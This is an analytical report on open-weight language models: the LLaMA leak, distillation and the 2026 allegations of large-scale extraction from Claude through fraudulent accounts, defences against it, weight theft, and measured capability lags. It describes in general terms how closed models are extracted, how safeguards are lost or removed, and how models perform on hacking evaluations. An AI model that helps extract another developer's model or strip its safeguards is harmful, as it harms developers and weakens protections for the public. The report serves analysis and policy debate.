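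Weights alone are often not enough to explain why a model behaves as it does. Researchers need the training data to find out which documents a model learned a fact from, and checkpoints saved during training to see when it learned grammar. Test scores can also mislead if the questions were in the training data, as OpenAI found with GPT-3. Anyone can search a fully open model's training data for those questions.

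The Swiss federal universities EPFL and ETH Zurich released a larger fully open model, Apertus, with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters, so its weights take up 140 gigabytes and fit on two 80-gigabyte chips. A university can run Apertus far more easily than Kimi K3, which is 40 times larger, and can also study how the developers of Apertus made it.

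Retraining Apertus would take about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula (6 × 70 billion parameters × about 15 trillion tokens), 20 times as much as training GPT-3 took. Its developers used a public supercomputer. A group without one has the instructions and the data, but could repeat the work only on a much smaller model.

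## How do models spread without their developer's consent?

A model can spread against its developer's wishes through a leak, theft or distillation by a rival. In 2022, Cottier knew of no leaked or stolen language models, but a prominent leak came about three months after he finished his study.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers it approved case by case, much as it had with OPT-175B. In early March someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies soon spread through file-sharing networks. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported a request on Meta's own code page to add a link to the leaked files.

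Cottier knew of no leak of OPT-175B. LLaMA was probably more tempting to copy because far more people could run it. At four bits per weight, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA takes up about 6.5 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a good home computer, while OPT-175B takes up nearly 88 gigabytes.

A Meta spokesperson defended sharing models with researchers, who could help evaluate them. Meta could still turn applicants away, but they could now get the same files elsewhere, and its licence restrained only people willing to obey it. For example, *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that researchers at Stanford University had announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, but held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta.

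Adapting LLaMA was cheap. One server with eight A100 chips, which Cottier had priced at $10 an hour, was enough to fine-tune the 13-billion-parameter version. The Stanford group trained Alpaca on answers from an OpenAI model, so it built on the work of both Meta and OpenAI. Other groups soon did the same, including Vicuna's developers, who claimed that their model had 90% of the quality of ChatGPT.

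Alpaca is weak evidence of what the leak made possible, because a university group could get LLaMA with Meta's permission. The leak mattered more to people whom Meta would not have approved. It also let more people use what researchers published on top of LLaMA, such as adapters, which are useless without the model they were made for.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many prompts and trains another model on them. The stronger model is called the teacher and the other model the student. The developer usually discards bad answers before training. If a mathematics problem has a known solution, for example, the developer can keep only the answers that reach the right result.

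The training is ordinary fine-tuning. It lowers the same kind of loss as GPT-3's training did, but the loss is usually calculated only on the tokens in the teacher's answer, not the prompt.

The original method, from 2015, trains the student on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word, which contain more information than a written answer. Suppose the teacher gives "blue" a probability of 60% and "grey" 30% as the next word after "The sky is". The student can learn both numbers at once. A written answer shows only which word came up that time, so the student would need many answers to learn how likely each word was. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) gives two reasons why developers still mostly train on written answers. Owners of closed models often withhold the probabilities, and models from different families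 split text into different tokens, so one model's probabilities don't apply directly to the other's tokens.

Distillation can turn API access into a partial substitute for weights. The customer still can't inspect or copy the teacher, but it owns the student and can run it privately, alter it and keep it after the teacher's owner closes the account. A former engineer at Alibaba told Reuters that distillation attracted companies short of chips because they could reuse the result of one expensive query. Once the teacher has solved a hard problem, the company can train on the solution as often as it likes.

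Unlike a copy, the student has its own design and weights, and someone must already have trained it to a fairly high standard. It also learns mainly from the kinds of answers its developer collected. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. This is plausible, since a student learns nothing about declining dangerous requests from thousands of answers about programming. Its developer can choose to train it separately to refuse such requests.

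A developer can train on a closed model's answers without meaning to. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on a model that works through problems step by step, acknowledges that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers say they did not add such text on purpose at that stage.

### Does the student learn skills or only style?

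In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how much a language model gained from training on ChatGPT's answers. They didn't need OpenAI's API for most of their data, because users had already posted so many conversations online. They gathered about 50,000 conversations from a sharing website, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 examples from public chat channels. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of this data.

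About 70 paid raters compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They judged roughly 70% of the best student's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but they were mostly judging style. On tests of factual knowledge, exam questions and programming, the students did no better than the original models and sometimes did worse. More training data did not help. In one example, a student's explanation of a technical method was as confident and well organised as ChatGPT's but completely wrong.

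Gudibande and colleagues had much more success with a narrower experiment, in which ChatGPT wrote about 6,000 questions and answers similar to those in Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. Students trained on these improved greatly on that test and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. The researchers concluded that copying one skill was feasible, but that matching ChatGPT broadly would take either an enormous and varied collection of answers or a better starting model.

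Later developers had both. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1 along with smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers, which include the reasoning steps as well as the result. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares R1 with four of these smaller models, all built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, on three benchmarks. AIME and MATH contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains hard science questions with four possible answers.

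| Model | Parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion (37 billion per token) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept most of R1's ability at mathematics with about a twentieth of its parameters. The smallest scored almost two-thirds lower than R1 on AIME, and only a little better than random guessing on GPQA. These scores don't show how much each student gained from distillation, since the Qwen models could already solve some of the problems. But Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the compute needed to train the starting model by a factor of several for GPQA and of hundreds or more for MATH.

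These results are compatible with those of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 required about 4 billion tokens of text, some 27 times the most that Gudibande and colleagues used. The Qwen models were also stronger than the early LLaMA models, and mathematics is a fairly narrow skill with answers that a program can check. However, DeepSeek was distilling its own model and could use all of R1's reasoning, while rivals who distil a closed model often see only the final answer.

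Small student models have limits that more data won't remove. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) describes training on the long reasoning of strong models as the main approach now. But it cites studies in which small students learned better from short solutions and got sharply worse after training on even a few long ones. These students also did not always gain most from the strongest teacher.

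### What Chinese researchers have published about it

Chinese researchers have openly described some of their use of American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and other records, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. In April 2025, researchers at Alibaba described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese.

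An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that military researchers had also trained Chinese systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

These documents are good evidence that the practice is common in China, because the people who did the work wrote them. But most describe projects much smaller than the training of a leading model, and they don't show how the companies developed their best models.

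### What American companies and agencies allege

When R1 came out, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's statement about web pages only partly addresses the accusation, because it covers the first stage of training and not the later fine-tuning.

Anthropic made a more detailed accusation on 23 February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million prompts and answers with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said that the prompts concentrated on programming, reasoning and the use of software tools, and that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly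 half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic said it had traced the accounts with high confidence, partly through network addresses and records of the requests, and that other companies had seen the same activity in some cases. Its claims are specific enough to take seriously. But outsiders don't have the records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and supports restrictions on selling them chips.

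On 8 September the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and FBI went further in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's name abroad) had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. For example, they said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

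Some of the advisory's dates can't be right. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. Neither model could have contributed to the original R1, released in January 2025, though DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3. This doesn't refute the main allegation, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly which models DeepSeek distilled to train each of its own.

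### What China replied

The Chinese government rejected the advisory the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own technological strength (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, accused the United States of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, Chen and Li (2026) wrote that the agencies had provided no evidence.

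Both governments agree that distillation is a legitimate technique, and so does Anthropic, which points out that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. The disagreement is about permission. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. The Chinese response that everyone distils doesn't address whether the six companies opened accounts under false pretences. Still, breaking a company's terms is not automatically theft. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in *Fortune* about Anthropic's accusation, placed it in a long debate over what separates fraud from standard practice.

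The charge of a double standard has some basis. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects, February 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert recalls that academics and makers of open models in the United States used to worry about the same terms. He knew of no action against any of the smaller developers. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American companies also build on Chinese work. But a company that builds a product on published weights generally has their developer's permission, so this is not the conduct that the agencies complained about.

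American and Chinese officials had already discussed the matter in Chengdu in July. The Americans warned that some of the activity could amount to intellectual property theft, according to people Reuters interviewed. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no specific commitment.

### How much of the narrowing gap does distillation explain?

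An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have come closer to American ones. The three agencies called it the core of the six companies' work. Two people who know how Chinese developers operate disagreed, saying it was one factor along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Lambert also doubted that distillation has been crucial. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to make a noticeable difference to a new model. He took the other two companies' use more seriously, estimating that it had yielded 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. For comparison, OLMo 3, an open model he helped to build, used about 20 billion tokens for its fine-tuning on examples. But he noted that a teacher model's answers sometimes make a student model worse for reasons that are hard to predict, so a company has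 to do research to benefit from them.

He also pointed out that the best models now depend on reinforcement learning, where most of the computing goes into the model's many attempts at each task, which it has to make itself. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, likewise says that developers use distilled answers mostly to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which brings the larger gains. It adds that Zyphra, too, distils from other models, because this costs far less than paying human experts.

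Epoch AI tried to compare the benefit of distillation with the disadvantage of having fewer chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI's guess, which it calls weak, is that distillation lets a developer get close to the leading models with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. It found little reason to think that inventing methods or borrowing them favours poorer companies nearly as much, which would make distillation the best single explanation of how those companies keep up.

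The figures behind that guess come from a few tests and from companies distilling their own models. To settle the question, someone would have to compare one of the Chinese companies' models with a version trained without answers from American models, and nobody outside those companies can do that. Distillation has probably saved them a good deal of time on particular skills, such as programming with software tools. But the public evidence doesn't establish that it is the main reason for their progress, especially since Moonshot and Zhipu also adopted methods that DeepSeek developed and published.

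It is also unclear whether a distilled model must remain weaker than its teacher. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 stated that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM-5.1. Lambert similarly argues that a version of Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, once outperformed the larger Opus, largely because it was distilled well from Opus. A distilled model can overtake its teacher if its developer adds enough further training.

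### What the defences are for

Companies are trying to detect distillation among ordinary requests, check who their customers are and warn each other about suspicious accounts. They also want to make their models' answers less useful for training other models. Hiding a model's reasoning is one way to do this, and Lambert thinks fear of distillation is probably why Google stopped showing users Gemini's reasoning.

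These measures have drawbacks for honest customers. Hiding a model's reasoning makes it harder for them to check how it reached an answer. The agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, and a company that wrongly suspected a researcher might spoil their experiment without their knowing. Anthropic says it is designing its safeguards not to make Claude worse for legitimate customers.

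Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to stop distillation completely while companies sell API access to their best models. A company could offer a model only inside its own products or only to chosen customers, but it would lose sales, and he did not expect any leading laboratory to give up its API soon.

### Theft of weights

An intruder who copied the weights would get the whole model, with none of the losses of distillation. Publicly known cases are very rare. Nova DasSarma, an engineer at Anthropic, said in a 2022 interview that she couldn't think of one, but added that a victim might well have kept the theft quiet. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, told Cottier that he knew only of a test at Microsoft, in which a model was stolen using phishing (deceptive messages). The company's own security team carried out the theft, and nobody outside the company received the model.

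The accusations of 2026 concern models' answers, not their weights, so they add nothing to this record. The lack of known thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. Leaked weights turn up in public, as LLaMA's did, but a thief who wanted an advantage over competitors would have good reason to keep the files secret, and the owner might never notice the copying.

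## How far behind the best closed models are open-weight ones?

In 2026 most estimates put the leading open-weight models two to eight months behind the best closed ones. This lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. The estimates vary because researchers use different tests, starting dates and definitions of a match.

### How to measure a lag

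In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's test score and finds the first day customers could use a closed model that scored at least as high. The lag is the number of days between that day and the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scores 337 on the index Raschka uses, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days. The lag is shortest on the day of release and grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Nobody had done so by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best closed model on that date, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

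The lag also depends on the choice of release date. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights for 4 November, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). The lag is 52 days if measured to the launch, which better shows how closely Moonshot follows Anthropic. The 64-day lag, measured to the promised weight release, better shows how long outsiders waited for weights of that quality.

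Raschka's scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The company's *AI Trends* describes the index as a single estimate of general capability across its tests. The company's better-known Intelligence Index is useful for comparing new models, but its contents change. Artificial Analysis lists nine tests in version 4.1.1, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine in version 5.0.1. The newer version includes revised versions of four of the old tests and drops the other five. A lag measured with one version may therefore not be comparable with a lag measured with the other.

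### The releases that set the pace

Raschka gives lags for five important releases, but only for the last two does he name the closed model that each matched. For the first three, the table lists the closed model whose release date fits the lag.

| Open-weight model | Developer (country) | Weights public | Closed model at that level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | July 2024 | GPT-4o | 71 days |
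| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | o1-preview | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | July 2026 | Probably GPT-5.5 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days |

DeepSeek-R1 attracted far more attention than Llama 3.1 405B but came longer after the closed model it matched. That model was o1-preview, the first that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, and other developers had to work out how to do such training.

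Open-weight models improved unevenly in the 18 months between R1 and Kimi K3. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 145.8 in July 2025, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored only 146.5 that December. Over the same months, closed models improved from 147.4 (xAI's Grok 4) to 153.7 (OpenAI's GPT-5.2). The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model.

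Open-weight models improved faster in 2026. In April, Moonshot, DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi released three strong models within days of each other. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) scored them at 52 to 54 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 60 for GPT-5.5 and 57 for the best models from Google and Anthropic.

### Compared with GPT-3

Meta announced OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3, 23 months after OpenAI described GPT-3. Raschka measures the gap slightly differently, by looking for any closed model with a matching score. OPT-175B fell slightly short of GPT-3, while GLM-130B, which came out after 27 months, matched it on the MMLU exams. People had to apply for the weights of both OPT-175B and GLM-130B.

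These differences are too small to explain why the lag fell from about two years to between two and six months, so open-weight models really are much closer behind the best closed models than they were in 2022.

### American and Chinese open-weight models

The American company Meta made the leading open-weight model in mid-2024, but Chinese companies have since taken the lead. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. It scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, five points below the Qwen model that Alibaba had published eleven days earlier.

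Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026, is the best American open-weight model on the Progress Index, with 323 points. The best Chinese one, K3.1 Pro, has 337. On 3 December, Ergo was 177 days behind the closed models and K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, so Ergo trailed K3.1 Pro by about three months.

Amazon's own test results are more mixed. On DeepSWE, a programming test, Amazon (2026) reports 77.9% for K3.1 Pro and 74.2% for Ergo. On a set of programming tasks from Amazon's businesses, whose data the company kept out of training, Ergo scored 65.4% and K3.1 Pro 58.6%. Amazon's engineers presumably built Ergo for this kind of work, so the second result is weak evidence that Ergo is better in general.

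### Other estimates

On Epoch AI's general index, the best open-weight model lagged behind the best closed model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these samples.

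This rule favors open-weight models. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months. Raschka also compares scores directly, so the six-month figure is the fairer comparison with his. Epoch AI's average also includes the weeks between releases, when the lag is growing, and covers an earlier period.

Small differences in score can change the lag by months, because the best closed score stays the same between releases and then jumps. Zhipu's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.9 on Epoch AI's index, just under the 150.0 of GPT-5, from August 2025. By Raschka's rule it was eight months behind. Kimi K2.6 came out 13 days later and scored 151.6, above GPT-5 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, so it was roughly five months behind. The two open-weight models' scores differ by less than two points, well within the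 margin of error.

Mozilla based its estimate on the length of tasks that models can complete. The research group METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Mozilla found that the closed models' horizon was 1.74 times as long as the open-weight models' and was doubling every 5.5 months. Growing by a factor of 1.74 takes log₂(1.74) ≈ 0.8 doublings, so the lag is 0.8 × 5.5 ≈ 4.4 months.

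Mozilla calls this a simplified reproduction of METR's method. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The figure is close to Epoch AI's four months, but this lends it only limited support because Epoch AI's estimate depends so much on what it counts as a match.

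The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate from October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, where GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. They were about seven months behind on a test of following IKEA furniture assembly in photographs. The lag can be even longer for models that run on a home computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer chip took up to a year to match the best closed ones.

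### Government tests

CAISI's April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much the estimated gap depends on the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found that it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

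pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when ability and difficulty are the same. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% to 97% on public mathematics tests, close to GPT-5.5's 96% to 100%. The gap was much wider on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 scored 60% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

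One explanation is that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to public tests. Epoch AI considers this plausible and says its own figures may understate the gap as a result. But PortBench also tests a different kind of task from exam questions, and the mathematics tests are so easy for these models that little difference could show. CAISI's results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

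CAISI is part of the American government, which has an interest in how Chinese models compare with American ones. But its methods were careful. It committed to its tests before seeing the results, used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one science test. A developer that chooses which results to publish can more easily make its model look good, so the eight-month figure is more credible than the two-month one.

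The same disagreement came up over GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the programmer yaroslavvb (2026), used the Intelligence Index to match the model with GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier. Zhipu had claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it scored 42% on PortBench, well below even Opus 4.6.

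In cybersecurity, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached the same result on 70 short tasks, with five attempts per task for each model. It also ran a longer test called The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this test as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore puts the lag at four to seven months. The institute treats the network test as weaker evidence because it has few such tests and cannot tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it planned poorly over long tasks. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open-weight models.

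| Estimate | Published | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, average for January to May | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on public and private tests | 8 months |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on public and private tests | About 6 months |
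| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

### Is the gap closing?

Jamie Dborin's *Prediction* (June 2026), a blog post for the AI company Doubleword, plots the lag on the Intelligence Index over time. The lag had been shrinking since about summer 2024. If it kept shrinking along a straight line fitted to the points, open-weight models would catch up completely on 3 December 2026.

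Dborin did not believe the prediction because, when he repeated the calculation for 18 of Artificial Analysis's measures, the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. In coding, open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, but on most of the other measures they had fallen moderately further behind. The 18 measures overlap because four of them are indexes that combine several tests, so this average is also rough. Still, it shows that a single index can give a misleading trend, particularly if it includes a lot of coding.

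Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on 3 December, the day the line reached zero. He used a different index from Dborin, but K3.1 Pro was clearly still behind.

Cloutier and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to draw one trend line through all these years. People design a benchmark to separate the models of their own time, and it stops being useful once developers have improved their models so much that nearly all score well. Cloutier and colleagues therefore divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agentic models, which carry out long tasks with software tools. At the start of each era, a leading laboratory moves ahead with a new method, and other developers work out what it did and catch up. Using separate tests for each era, the researchers found that the time open models took to match the era's first closed model halved from one era to the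 next.

The idea of cycles fits the record well, including R1's long lag behind the first reasoning model. The evidence for the halving is weaker, because three eras give only two comparisons, and these depend on where each era is said to begin and which model is said to have opened it. Matching the first closed model of an era is also easier than matching the current leader, since closed models have usually improved in the meantime.

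Mozilla found that the time horizon of open-weight models was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would gain 1/3.9 − 1/5.5 ≈ 0.075 doublings a month and close the remaining gap of 0.8 doublings in about 11 months, or by August 2027. This is the same kind of extrapolation as Dborin's line and deserves the same caution.

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of three months since January 2023. In early 2026 its estimate was slightly higher, at four months. In cybersecurity, by contrast, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw the gap narrow, from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. In its newest tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos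 5* (2026) concludes that the gap "has broadly held" since July.

Together, the estimates show open-weight models catching up in coding and, until mid-2026, in cybersecurity, but they do not show that the overall lag has fallen steadily since 2024.

### Where closed models keep a larger lead

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in what a model can do. In July the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together on The Last Ones. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. In another test the models had to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 failed to run its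 own code on the target in all 41 cases, whereas the best closed models succeeded in 20 on average.

Open-weight models are also weaker on long documents. In one test, a model has to find several facts hidden in a text of a million tokens. Mozilla reports scores of 89% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, although Google's model was two months older.

Open-weight models do better on some kinds of practical work than on others. Kimi K3 took first place in a public contest where developers vote on website designs without knowing which model made them. It also scored within a point of OpenAI's best model on a test of command-line work. But on professional tasks such as reports and analyses, Claude Fable 5 led it by 92 Elo points. Under the standard Elo formula, a lead that size means judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

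Amazon's tests of K3.1 Pro show a similar split. It beat Claude Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, 77.9% to 71.3%, but lost on Amazon's private tasks, 58.6% to 85.3%. It still did slightly better on those tasks than GPT-5.5, which came out in April. Going by the models Amazon tested, K3.1 Pro was therefore less than six and a half months behind even on the private tasks when its weights came out.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

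These estimates can include only closed models that testers have been able to use. Epoch AI points out that leading laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for commercial, competitive or safety reasons, and Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached a given score privately before any public model did. DeepMind had Gopher for a year before disclosing it. If a laboratory keeps its best model private for three months before selling it, its actual lead over the best open-weight model is three months longer than the published lag.

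Developers of open-weight models can also hold models back, but Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after launching it, which left little time to keep that model from outsiders. Outsiders don't know how long either open-weight or closed developers wait before launch, so the published lags measure the gap between released products, not between what the laboratories have developed.

For cybersecurity, the published lag can also overstate how much more an ordinary user can do with a closed model. CAISI tested closed models such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 without some of the safeguards that paying customers face. A closed model may refuse a customer's request for a hacking task it is able to do, while people who run GLM-5.2 on their own machines can remove its safeguards.

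## Why do some developers release weights and others keep them?

OpenAI has kept the weights of its leading models private since GPT-3, while Moonshot published those of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days after launching it. Developers usually cite safety, research or fair access as reasons for their decisions. They say less about money, so outsiders have to infer commercial motives from what each company sells.

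### Motives in the first two years

NVIDIA published the code for Megatron-LM but not the model, and Shevlane inferred that it published the code because the code helps sell its chips. AI21 Labs sold access to Jurassic-1-Jumbo, and if it had released the weights, it could have lost customers to anyone else who hosted them. The company's stated reason was that an API would speed up AI development and bring the technology to more people. The API's free tier fits this explanation, but a free tier also attracts customers and lets a company see how people use its model.

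AI21 Labs once trained a model similar to GPT-2 and held it back to match OpenAI's release timetable, although it did not think the risks required this. It said it did so out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the question.

Google had more reason to fear misuse, according to Iulia Turc, who worked there. She told Cottier that ethical concerns were the most important reason Google had not released its dialogue model LaMDA. She acknowledged that this could sound like public relations, but she believed that all the managers above her were genuinely worried. Google's reluctance to use such models even in its own internal products supports her account, because a company that only wanted to protect its sales would have had no reason to hold back there. Google has since built its Gemini models into many products and sells access to them, but it still keeps the weights, so commercial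 reasons probably matter more now.

EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience released models partly because other developers had not released theirs. Zhang and colleagues complained in their paper on OPT-175B that restricted access was slowing research on bias, toxicity and reliability. BigScience wanted more than a few industrial laboratories to have full access to large models, and EleutherAI hoped to encourage safety research. None of the three was selling access to a large language model, so they lost few sales by releasing their own.

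Even the developers that kept their weights private published their designs and training settings. Cottier guessed that they did this to make their results credible and to attract researchers, who want recognition for work that others can check.

### Did the leaders become more secretive?

In 2022 Cottier was 70% confident that the three leading developers, Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would publish less, on average, in every later year than they did then. He expected secrecy to become more valuable as models improved, because it protects a technical lead and trade secrets, attracts less attention from regulators and limits misuse.

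The forecast of greater secrecy has been right about technical details. All three leading companies had described the size, design and training data of their largest models in some depth. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, data and training compute, citing competition and safety. The companies could hardly become more secretive about weights, since none of them had published the weights of a GPT-3-like model. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their most advanced models closed. OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some weaker models, so they look somewhat less secretive if one counts everything they release.

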